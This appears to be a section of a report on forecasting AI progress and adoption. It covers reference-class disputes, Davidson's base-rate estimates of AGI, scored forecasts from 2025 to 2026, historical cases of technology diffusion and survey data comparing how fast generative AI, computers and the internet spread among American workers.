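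### The dispute over the outside view

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, have argued for years about whether an outside view of AI is possible. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, maintained that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI. Hanson (2005), replying under the same title, proposed a class that anyone could use, consisting of predictions of events that the predictor called unprecedented. Forecasters could count how many of those events happened and how long they took. Yudkowsky objected that people who choose a class after forming their question will choose one that gives the answer they want. Hanson replied that detailed forecasts are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement, just as simple linear models often beat expert intuition.

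Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepted the experiments that favour the outside view. In one, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, as they said they usually did. He thought it reasonable to predict from past cases without further argument when they resemble the new case as closely as they resemble each other and the same causes are probably at work. But he denied that these experiments justify doing the same when someone compares self-improving AI with the invention of farming.

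Yudkowsky used the term "reference class tennis" for arguments in which each side picks a different reference class. One writer had put belief in a coming "singularity" in the class of prophecies of a new world, with an alleged success rate of 0%. Hanson preferred the class of past growth transitions. If he had to pick, Yudkowsky would choose the origin of life and the arrival of human design, which suggest that people who expect things to go on as before will look foolish. Whatever happens, someone can claim afterwards that their class was the right one. Yudkowsky preferred to reason from causes and accept weak, vague predictions.

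Hanson replied in the comments that he had engaged with Yudkowsky's arguments at length and was not trying to end the conversation. He saw inside and outside views as two ends of a continuum, and wanted to know how well people had tested the concepts a forecast relies on. He asked for the track record of two such concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improvement."

Yudkowsky seems right that the experiments do not support Hanson's use of two or three very different transitions. Hanson's own forecasts also show how much the choice of class matters. The growth transitions suggested that a huge change might be overdue, but he saw no difference between the AI boom and earlier ones, and AI Impacts records that he thought AI was probably at least a century away. But the vague predictions Yudkowsky recommends are hard to score, and forecasters who are never scored have little chance to discover that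 they are overconfident.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later helped write the AI 2027 scenario, complained that the two sides were often not discussing the same method. People used "outside view" to mean using reference classes, but also extrapolating a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, adjusting for a suspected bias, and even feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. By his rough estimate, only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, so the good results from reference class forecasting gave the other methods undeserved credit. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method. Some readers replied that people usually make clear which method they mean. Kokotajlo's advice is still useful for an official, because "the outside view is against it" could mean either that someone has counted similar past cases or that someone finds the idea strange.

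### Using several classes at once

Tom Davidson tried to avoid relying on a single reference class. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, he estimated the chance that someone would build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He considered only how much effort people had made without success, and deliberately ignored how AI works and how close it seemed to AGI.

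He began with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance that something will happen on the next try based only on the record so far. After n failures and no successes, the rule puts that chance at 1 in n + 2. AI research began in 1956, so by 2020 there had been 64 years without AGI. The rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036. But it also implies that researchers had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year, which is absurd.

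Davidson therefore replaced the 50% with a first-year chance of 1 in N and used reference classes to choose N. In the simplest version of his model, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

m ÷ (N + n + m − 1)

If N is 300, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is 16 ÷ (300 + 64 + 16 − 1), or 4.2%. The third column below gives the result of this formula for each of his classes.

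| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 300 (conservative) to 1 in 50 (optimistic) | 4% to 12% | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1 in 130 | Below 8% | Somewhat informative |
| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1 in 100 | Below 9% | Weakly informative |
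| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1 in 170 | About 6% | Least informative |

For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and allowed for the failures that such a list leaves out. The third class is a check on the method, because giving every ambitious technology a high chance of success would imply more breakthroughs per decade than anyone expects. The conjectures have the best data, but proving one is not much like building AGI.

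Davidson settled on 1 in 300, without a formula for combining the classes. The number of researchers and the amount of computing power were growing fast, so the 16 years to 2036 would contain far more effort than the same number of earlier years. His central estimate was 4% when he measured effort in calendar years, 8% in researchers' working years, and 15% in computing power. He gave the three measures equal weight, assigned a 10% probability to AGI being impossible, and arrived at 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave anything from 1% to 18%.

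Davidson says the weights rest on intuition, so the reference class problem remains, but readers can see how much each choice matters. The long failure to build AGI has little effect on the estimate. 64 years of failure lower an initial annual chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. Someone who gives AGI almost no chance of arriving by 2036 must therefore think that it already looked centuries away in 1956.

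Davidson meant the 8% as a starting point, to be adjusted for evidence about AI itself. Anyone who still used it unchanged in December 2026 would be ignoring almost six years of such evidence.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored forecasts of AI progress from the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that the public underestimated progress the most, along with superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be slower than it was. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who had expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

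Todd used LEAP, a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public who answer the same questions. He had joined as a forecaster in August 2025 and was more bullish than most of the panel, so the typical forecast in the first two rows below was even further off than his.

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| **Capability:** score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
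| **Capability:** score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| **Capability:** length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| **Capability:** solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem announced in September 2026 |
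| **Revenue:** OpenAI and Anthropic combined, annualised | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| **Use:** share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| **Productivity and jobs** | No large effect yet on GDP or employment (most forecasters) | No large effect |

The errors are smaller for forecasts of AI's economic effects than for forecasts of its capabilities. The announcement in mathematics came about 28 years before the researchers' median date, while the share of work tasks was less than two percentage points above the forecast. AI's capabilities may have advanced faster than expected while the rest of the economy changed at about the expected speed. But the rows also cover different periods, and a forecast of a small share over a few months has less room for error.

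A single set of forecasts can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. AI 2027, published in 2025, is a scenario in which AI advances from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress had reached about 65% of its pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. Todd puts it at 70% to 90%. But the scenario's forecast for the largest AI company's earnings was too low. It predicted $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd expected the frontier companies to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, and thinks this may prove too high.

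Surveys about the distant future also produce different forecasts for AI's capabilities and for their effects. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey in which the median researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but expected the full automation of labour only in 2116. Both dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey, the first by 13 years and the second by 48. Part of the 69-year gap may reflect the time deployment takes. But the wording of a question can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years, and respondents who move a date by 48 years in one year can't have had firm grounds for it.

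The LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030 cannot be checked yet. Their median forecasts were that AI would assist with 18% of American working hours and use 7% of the country's electricity. They expected autonomous vehicles to make 20% of American rideshare trips, up from 0.27% in late 2024, while the public expected 12%.

### Did base rates fail?

Forecasters of AI benchmark results had two base rates to choose from, the pace of improvement up to 2024 and the faster pace afterwards. Early in 2025, nobody knew whether the faster trend would last. Todd says his forecasts were often halfway between the two, which is what Kahneman and Tversky's correction gives when r is 0.5 and the older trend is the class average. This was a sensible hedge, but the faster trend continued. The error came from the choice of which past years to count, which is a reference class problem.

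Todd also misread the scale. Benchmark scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, so going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who saw a gain of two points and expected another two would have been far too cautious, even with a well-chosen trend.

The mathematics forecasts failed for a different reason. Davidson's rate of 1 in 170 a year describes conjectures that human mathematicians were trying to prove. According to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so the old rate no longer applies. In Yudkowsky's terms, the balls now come from another barrel. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving a famous problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. That expectation was a judgement about how AI works, so reasoning from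 causes failed here as well.

The superforecasters earned their reputation largely on geopolitical questions, where the safest guess is often that little will change within a year. They may have carried the habit of expecting little change into a field where the most reliable pattern was rapid change. This is only a plausible guess, because Todd's scores measure how far off they were, not how they reasoned.

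The record covers only one short period, and the forecasts' errors are not independent. A single burst of progress raised the scores in mathematics and programming, and probably the revenue too. If the faster trend had ended in mid-2025, the cautious forecasters would have looked right on most of these questions. Todd, who chose which forecasts to score, had argued publicly that AGI might arrive by 2030. Sarma and colleagues warn that the field still has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust.

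### Where caution was right

People who doubted bold claims about AI have often been right. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes Herbert Simon and Allen Newell's 1958 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which did not happen until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years, and in 1970 Marvin Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. All three were founders of the field. The archive lists predictions that failed or are still open, but none that came true, so it can't be used to calculate how often such predictions fail.

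AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) also counts successes, but it picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than average. By September 2026 it had settled five of them. AI did reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but it did not write 90% of code, become smarter than any human or join the workforce as agents by the dates company leaders had given.

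The fifth prediction came from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Bolt (2026), in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, reports that Hinton has admitted to being wrong about the jobs, and argues that AI has made such workers more productive without replacing them. Hinton had based a forecast about jobs on a forecast about what AI could do. But reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and if each scan becomes cheaper to read, doctors may order more of them.

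## How fast did earlier technologies spread, and why?

People who expect AI to spread slowly and people who expect it to spread quickly both cite examples from the history of technology. Steamships took more than a century to reach the average country, while 4G mobile networks took two years. To choose between such precedents, a forecaster has to know what caused the delays.

### Adoption lags across countries

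The best-known estimates come from the economists Comin and Hobijn (2008). In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, they used data from 1820 to 2003 on 15 technologies, including railways, telephones, electricity, cars and personal computers, in 166 countries. For each technology, they estimated the adoption lag, the number of years between its invention and its adoption in each country. The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. The published version (Comin and Hobijn 2010) put the average at 45.

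Few countries recorded the year they first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred it from how use grew later. In their model, use grows fastest just after adoption and then settles towards a steady trend, so a country where growth in use is slowing more sharply than elsewhere probably started later. They date steam and motor ships from an American patent of 1788 and estimate that the United States adopted them in 1813, Argentina in 1868, Japan in 1901 and Nigeria in 1959. These lags range from 25 to 171 years.

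The method often fails. Comin and Hobijn had enough data for 1,278 technology-country pairs, but for almost a third of them, the estimate put adoption more than ten years before the technology was invented. They excluded those pairs from their results.

Differences between technologies explained 54% of the variation in adoption lags, and differences between countries only 18%. Newer technologies spread faster. On average, the lag was 4.3 years shorter for a technology invented ten years later, and this trend was about as steep before 1950 as after. It can't continue forever, because at that rate a lag of 14 years would shrink to nothing for a technology invented 33 years later.

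Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended this work to 31 technologies in 139 countries for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency. They found an average lag of 41 years. Lags were about 1.1% shorter for each later year of invention, or roughly 10% per decade, and a lag that shrinks by a constant percentage never reaches zero.

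They also estimated depth of use by comparing how intensively developing and advanced economies use a technology once they have it. The last column below shows their estimates converted into percentages.

| Technology | Dated from | Average lag in years | Depth of use in developing economies (advanced economies = 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 | 62% |
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 | 74% |
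| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Tractors | 1892 | 65 | 57% |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 | 81% |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 | 76% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| 3G networks | 2001 | 7 | 98% |
| 4G networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

The trend towards shorter lags has large exceptions. Solar power took longer to arrive than cars did, although it was invented 69 years later. The paper's abstract gives an average lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, but its results include only two such technologies, 3G and 4G, with lags of seven and two years.

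Early arrival also doesn't guarantee heavy use. Across all 31 technologies, developing economies used what they had adopted about 53% as intensively as advanced economies did. Among technologies invented before 1990, later inventions showed a smaller gap between the two groups in arrival times but a larger gap in intensity of use. A forecaster who knew only that the arrival gap was shrinking would have expected developing economies to catch up much faster than they did.

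### Electric factories

A nineteenth-century factory usually had one large steam engine or water wheel. It turned a shaft that ran the length of the ceiling, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) explains that the machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, even if that was a bad order for making the product. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop a whole room.

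Manufacturers began using electric motors in about 1883, but most early adopters just replaced the steam engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. In the 1890s some factories adopted group drive, in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. Unit drive, with a motor on every machine, removed the shafts. Electric motors made up less than 5% of the capacity for driving machinery in American factories in 1899, 25% in 1909 and 78% in 1929.

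Factories gained far more from rearranging the work than from saving energy. Group drive typically cut a factory's coal use by 20% to 25%, but energy was at most about 3% of the cost of a product, so the saving was less than 1% of total cost. Without overhead shafts, managers could place machines in the order in which the product needed them, move materials with overhead cranes and use floor space that had been good only for storage. The US Government Printing Office added forty presses without enlarging its building.

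In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised reports from manufacturers that had adopted electricity. Their output had often risen by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. The typical gain was probably smaller, because these firms had chosen electricity and were pleased enough with it to tell their colleagues.

The effect of electric power on national productivity figures came later. Output per hour of work in American manufacturing grew by 1.3% a year before 1919 and by 3.1% a year afterwards. Output per unit of capital halved between 1879 and 1919, then rose by half in the next ten years. In a well-known 1990 article, the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done little for productivity. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the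 surge after the First World War to a new type of factory built around electric power, which saved on buildings and equipment as well as labour.

The wait had several causes. Electricity was expensive for large users in the early 1890s, and engineers advised against unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, because the separate motors needed five to seven times the total capacity of one motor driving the same group of machines. David emphasised that replacing an old factory cost more than it gained as long as the building and its shafts still worked, so the best layouts appeared mostly in new plants. One shoe factory in Maine was still using an electric motor to turn its old line shafts in 1962.

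The timing fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. The United States also restricted immigration in the early 1920s, which made labour scarcer and gave manufacturers another reason to use less of it. Crocker's reports help separate the two explanations because they describe gains in individual factories twenty years before the national surge, when immigration was still high.

### Tractors and wages

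American farms had almost no tractors in 1910 and more than four million by 1960, which seems slow for a machine that replaced the horse. Manuelli and Seshadri, in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*, reproduced this slow spread with a standard economic model in which farmers buy a tractor as soon as it pays. They argue that farmers' lack of credit, small farms and reluctance to change, which economists have blamed for the delay, are not needed to explain it.

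One reason is that tractors were much worse in 1910 than in 1940. Early models could pull a plough but could not cultivate between rows of growing corn, so a corn farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. By the 1930s manufacturers were selling general-purpose tractors that could do both jobs.

Manuelli and Seshadri consider wages even more important. Working with horses takes many more hours, which matters little when labour is cheap. Suppose that a tractor costs a farmer $60 a year more than a team of horses and saves 200 hours of work. If labour costs 20 cents an hour, the tractor saves $40 in wages, so the farmer keeps the horses. At 40 cents an hour it saves $80, so the farmer buys the tractor, even though the machine and its price are the same. Stokey (2018) shows in *Technology Diffusion* that real wages were roughly flat until 1930, fell slightly and then rose sharply in the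 1940s.

A model without obstacles can fit the data even if some farmers faced them. The farmers who could not borrow in the 1930s may also have been those for whom a tractor was not yet profitable, and the totals are not detailed enough to distinguish the two explanations. Still, the case shows that slow adoption is not in itself evidence of ignorance or conservatism. Someone who forecast tractor sales in 1930 from farmers' attitudes would have missed the main change, which was in the cost of farming without a tractor.

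### The telephone exchange

Telephone operators originally connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented a machine that could do this in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919. Dial service reached 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940. AT&T replaced its last local operators in 1978, on an island off California with about 2,000 inhabitants.

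Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, chose this case because the usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply to AT&T. The company had capital and good engineers, made its own equipment, and knew the invention well. It also had a strong need to save labour, since operators were more than half of its workforce.

Part of the delay was technical. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it neither saved much money nor improved the service. The machines took about another decade to match operators on speed and accuracy.

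Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the rest of the early delay to operators' other work. Besides connecting calls, operators timed them, wrote the tickets used for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who had made a mistake. A machine that only connected calls would have left all this undone. Callers in large cities also asked for an exchange by name before giving four digits, and they could not enter a name on a dial that had only numbers. AT&T eventually put letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange.

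Each exchange that changed over also needed new wiring, telephones and directories, and sometimes a new building. The company had to teach the public to dial. Its costs shifted from wages to equipment, but it could not change its prices without regulators' approval.

Census records show some of this reorganisation. Feigenbaum and Gross tracked cities of up to 100,000 people before and after they changed to dial, and compared them with cities that had not yet changed. The number of operators fell by nearly half, while telephone companies employed more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers. AT&T's engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators, but long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies still required people. The census doesn't show how many years of the delay this reorganisation caused, so that part of the argument depends on company documents.

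AT&T had solved most of these problems by 1919, so the next 59 years have a different explanation, the size of the market. The number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers, and 45,000 subscribers have more than a billion. Operators therefore became less adequate as a city grew, while one person could run a small town's switchboard cheaply. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some dial service, compared with 31% of those ranked 101 to 500 and 7% of smaller ones.

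AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this time, and a company with competitors might have moved faster. Feigenbaum and Gross argue that regulation, if anything, favoured machines, because AT&T could use spending on equipment to justify higher prices. Still, the early adoption of Strowger's system by a few small independent companies gives some support to the idea that competition mattered. Many of these were in rural areas, where they could not easily staff a switchboard all night, so they had a different reason from AT&T to buy the machine. They probably also had much less to reorganise.

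Some inventions spread quickly without such changes. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid corn, which farmers adopted quickly where it suited local conditions because they could plant it much like any other seed. Vaccines and antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without medicine having to be reorganised. AT&T is therefore a good analogy only for a technology that takes over a task on which many other tasks depend. Hybrid corn may be a better analogy when the task stands alone.

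### The Bass model

A forecaster often needs to know what share of people will have adopted a technology after five or ten years. A common tool for this is the model that Frank Bass, a marketing scholar, published in 1969. It assumes that people adopt for two reasons. Some do so unprompted by other adopters, perhaps because of advertising, and the parameter p measures how strong this tendency is. Others imitate people who already have the product, and q measures that. If a share F of eventual adopters already has the product, each of the rest adopts at a rate of p + qF a year. The share that has adopted after t years is then

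F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) ÷ (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.38. After five years, e^(−0.41 × 5) is about 0.129 and q/p is about 12.7, so the share is 0.871 ÷ 2.63, or 33%. The table shows results for this pair and two others, all chosen for illustration.

| Years after launch | p = 0.03, q = 0.38 | p = 0.01, q = 0.20 | p = 0.03, q = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
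| 2 | 8.5% | 2.4% | 7.1% |
| 5 | 33% | 8% | 22% |
| 10 | 81% | 25% | 54% |

Half of the eventual adopters have the product after six and a half years with the first pair, and after almost fifteen years with the second.

Forecasters can tell little from early sales about which curve a product is on. The first and third columns differ by 27 percentage points after ten years but by only 0.3 after one, because there are few adopters to imitate at first. A small error in counting the first buyers could hide that early difference. A product not yet on sale has no sales figures. Forecasters therefore borrow p and q from an earlier product they consider similar, so their forecasts rely on a historical analogy.

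Paul Goodwin, Karima Dyussekeneva and Sheik Meeran tested this practice on consumer electronics in *The Use of Analogies in Forecasting the Annual Sales of New Electronics Products* (2013). They used the sales histories of earlier products to forecast those of later ones, and the forecasts often had large errors. The table suggests one reason. A forecaster who uses the first pair of values for a product that follows the second will predict more than three times as many adopters after ten years as there will be. The formula gives a share of eventual adopters, not of the population. If only half of all households will ever want the product, 81% of eventual adopters is about 40% of households, and p and q don't measure how many households will ever want it.

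A good fit doesn't show that people imitate each other, either, because the same S-shaped curve can appear when buyers ignore one another but differ in how much they would gain. As the price falls or wages rise, more of them find the purchase worthwhile. Tractors spread this way, so someone who used their value of q for a new farm machine would in effect be assuming that wages will again rise as they did in the 1940s.

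Even a curve fitted to a technology's own early history can mislead. A logistic curve, which resembles the Bass model without the unprompted adopters, predicts 93% for 1929 when fitted to the electric share of factory power in 1899 and 1909. The actual figure was 78%. The logistic shape may also be wrong for depth of use. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not follow a logistic curve when the data include how intensively adopters use them. People can keep finding new uses for electricity long after every house has it, so there is no obvious ceiling for the curve to approach.

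### Biases in the record

Histories of technology leave out most failures. Fink and colleagues chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, and for which the data covered the early stages of their spread. Their average wait of 41 years therefore applies only to technologies that succeeded. Such averages exclude failures like the video telephone service that AT&T began selling in 1970 and soon gave up for lack of customers. As in the example of Kahneman's curriculum team, a forecaster has to estimate separately the chance that a technology never becomes widely used.

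Late adopters are missing too, which makes recent technologies seem to have spread faster than they did. Comin and Hobijn required more than ten years of observations for each country, and their data end in 2003. They date the internet from 1983, so the sample could include only countries that had adopted it by about 1993, and the longest possible lag was about ten years. A country that adopted it in 2000 was left out, so it did not raise the average lag. For steamships, the same rule allowed lags of just over two centuries.

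This can't account for the whole trend, because lags were already falling among technologies invented before 1950, and the data leave much more time for late adopters of those technologies to appear. But the very short lags of the newest technologies do partly reflect when the data end.

The start date also matters, and the choice is often arbitrary. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a prototype that General Motors developed in 1973, which gives an average lag of 37 years. The lag would be more than a century if counted from the 1890s, when electric cars were already on American streets, and close to zero if counted from the first mass-market models, around 2010. The end date is also doubtful, because it may only be the year the data begin. A lag of 37 years from 1973 ends in 2010, the first year of their data on electric cars. For tractors, about half of the 86 countries have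 a lag of 69 years, which would mean that some forty countries adopted the tractor in 1961. It is more likely that their statistics begin that year.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, separate three possible starting points: the breakthrough, the first usable product and the product that becomes a mass standard. For electricity, they date the breakthrough to 1879–1882, when Edison developed his lamp and opened a power station in New York, and the first usable product to 1896, when a transmission line from Niagara Falls began operating. By about 1920, electric motors had become the main source of power in American factories, 38 years after the New York station opened but only 24 after the Niagara line did. Dial telephones took 51 years to reach 60% of AT&T's network counting from Strowger's invention, but 21 counting from the installation in Norfolk. Comparisons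 between two technologies should count from the same stage for both, or the results will mostly reflect the choice of dates.

Finally, most of the data count what people own or could use, because sales and equipment are easier to count than the work a technology does. The 3G and 4G figures measure how many people live within reach of a network, including those without a phone, so developing economies can appear to use 4G more intensively than advanced ones. Similarly, the factory figures measure installed motor horsepower. Unit drive needed several times as much horsepower as group drive to do the same work, so part of the rise to 78% came from spare capacity. The mill in Taftville already counted as electric in 1895, although its looms still ran on shafts and belts.

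## Is AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

American workers have taken up AI faster than they took up computers, if both are measured from the same stage of development. Whether AI has also spread faster than the internet depends on the start date, whom a survey asks, and what it counts as use, since a worker who asks a chatbot one question a month may count as a user.

### A survey designed for comparison

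In October 1984 the Current Population Survey, the US government's monthly survey of households, asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later, Bick, Blandin and Deming used that question as a template for the survey in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They asked more than 10,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 whether they used generative AI for their job, and whether they used it outside work. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, audio or video in response to a prompt.

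The economists measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market product. They chose the IBM PC, released in August 1981, for computers and ChatGPT, launched in November 2022, for AI. They dated the internet from April 1995, when the National Science Foundation retired its own network and opened the internet to commercial traffic. They say they chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT.

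| | AI, after 2 years | Computers, after 3 years | Internet, after 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any use (share of people) | 39% | 20% | 20% |
| Use at work (share of workers) | 27% | 25% | Not measured separately |
| Use outside work (share of people) | 34% | 5% | Not measured separately |

AI's lead over computers came almost entirely from use outside work. At work, the two technologies were close.

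The respondents belonged to a commercial online panel, which might attract people who like new technology. But 29% of them used ChatGPT, close to the 27% in an earlier Pew survey that sampled postal addresses and included people without internet access. The wording of the old survey may matter more. It asked about "a computer", so a clerk using a terminal on an older mainframe could truthfully say yes. Some of the 25% had probably used computers before 1981, in which case the PC itself spread more slowly than the table suggests.

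The economists later found that the order of their questions had lowered the AI figures. They had first asked whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the rest, so some people may have said no to finish sooner. In August 2025 they gave half of a new sample the old order and asked the other half about use first. Bick and colleagues report in the online appendix to the published paper that 80% said they had heard of it under the old order and 88% under the new one.

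The correction raised the 2024 figures by five or six percentage points. The working paper described adoption at work as equal in speed to the PC's, but the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2026) calls it faster.

The economists also run a quarterly tracker of generative AI adoption. The overall adoption rate rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the latest figure. Over the same period, the adoption rate for work rose from 33.3% to 45.2% of employed adults.

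The figures above cover only the United States. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that 43% of American workers used AI for their jobs in early 2026, compared with 36% in the United Kingdom and 26% in Italy. The gap was wider in the share of working hours spent using AI, which was more than three times as large in the United States as in Italy.

### The same comparison from different start dates

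Esposito and Zhang measure adoption from the release of the first usable product instead of the one that became a mass standard. They count from 1977 for computers, when the Apple II and two rivals came out, and from February 2019 for AI, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-2. They keep 1995 as the starting year for the internet. Using these dates, they judge AI's spread at work to be fast "but not without precedent".

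AI reached 45% of American workers in the second quarter of 2026. Computers were at 46% in 1993 and the internet at 42% in 2001. The table shows how long each took to reach that level, counted from different starting dates. The third starting date is the technical breakthrough, which Esposito and Zhang date to the microprocessor in 1971 for computers and to AlexNet, an image-recognition system, in 2012 for AI.

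| Clock starts at | AI | Computers | Internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass standard (ChatGPT, IBM PC) | 3.5 years | 12 years | 6 years |
| First usable product (GPT-2, Apple II) | 7 years | 16 years | 6 years |
| Breakthrough (AlexNet, microprocessor) | 13.5 years | 22 years | No date given |

AI spread faster than computers in every row, but its lead shrinks as the start date moves earlier. Computers took more than three times as long as AI in the first row and about 1.6 times as long in the third. AI took little more than half as long as the internet when measured from ChatGPT, but slightly longer when measured from GPT-2.

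The second row slightly understates how fast AI has spread compared with computers and the internet. Shops sold the Apple II to the public, and companies sold internet access in 1995, whereas GPT-2 was a research model that few people outside the field could use. The internet also existed long before 1995. Comin and Hobijn, for example, date it from 1983, 18 years before it reached 42% of workers.

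The right starting date depends on the decision. A manager who wants to know how fast staff will take up a finished product should count from ChatGPT. An official who sees a new capability in a laboratory and wants to know when it will be in common use should count from GPT-2 or earlier, because the wait includes the years before there is a usable product.

Comparisons of home use also mix people with households. Esposito and Zhang find that AI reached 39% to 45% of adults in its fifth and sixth years, about the same as the share of households with internet access in the internet's fifth year. But a household counts as connected even if only one member goes online, so the internet figure overstates the share of people who used it.

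### Many users, few hours

The questions from 1984 recorded whether people used a computer but not for how long, so they can't provide an equivalent curve for hours of use. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed adults had used generative AI for work in the previous week. By workers' own estimates, it assisted with 6.3% of all working hours and saved 2.2%. If these users worked average hours, they used it for about 16% of their working time, or about six and a half hours in a 40-hour week.

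Since the third quarter of 2024, the share of weekly users had grown by about two-fifths and the share of assisted hours by about half. Most of the growth in hours therefore came from additional users. The blog concludes that existing users are also relying on AI more heavily. However, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) finds that average weekly hours of use among people who use AI at work have been flat since November 2024. Both may be right, because if newcomers use AI lightly, the average can stay flat while experienced users do more with it.

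The August 2026 version of that paper also examines individual tasks. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, the researchers showed each worker the ten tasks that a government database lists as most important for their occupation. Workers marked the tasks they did, then the ones they regularly used AI for.

In more than 80% of occupations, over a fifth of workers used AI for something. But only 2.8% of tasks had a majority of workers using AI, and no task exceeded 70%. For example, 81% of computer programmers used AI, but the most AI-assisted task in the whole survey, reading documents to gather technical information, reached only 61%. Occupations with very high rates have many tasks with moderate rates, so most workers use AI for at least one part of their job.

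The researchers call this pattern "widespread but shallow", meaning that in most occupations and tasks fewer than half of workers use AI. This doesn't quite measure depth of use, because an analyst who has AI write a whole report counts the same as one who asks it for a better opening sentence. The surveys also miss AI that people don't notice, such as automatic writing suggestions, and the hours figures may miss work that an agent does unattended.

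Executives also report light use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. On average, 69% of firms used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours. More than 90% said AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years, and 89% said the same of productivity, measured as sales per employee.

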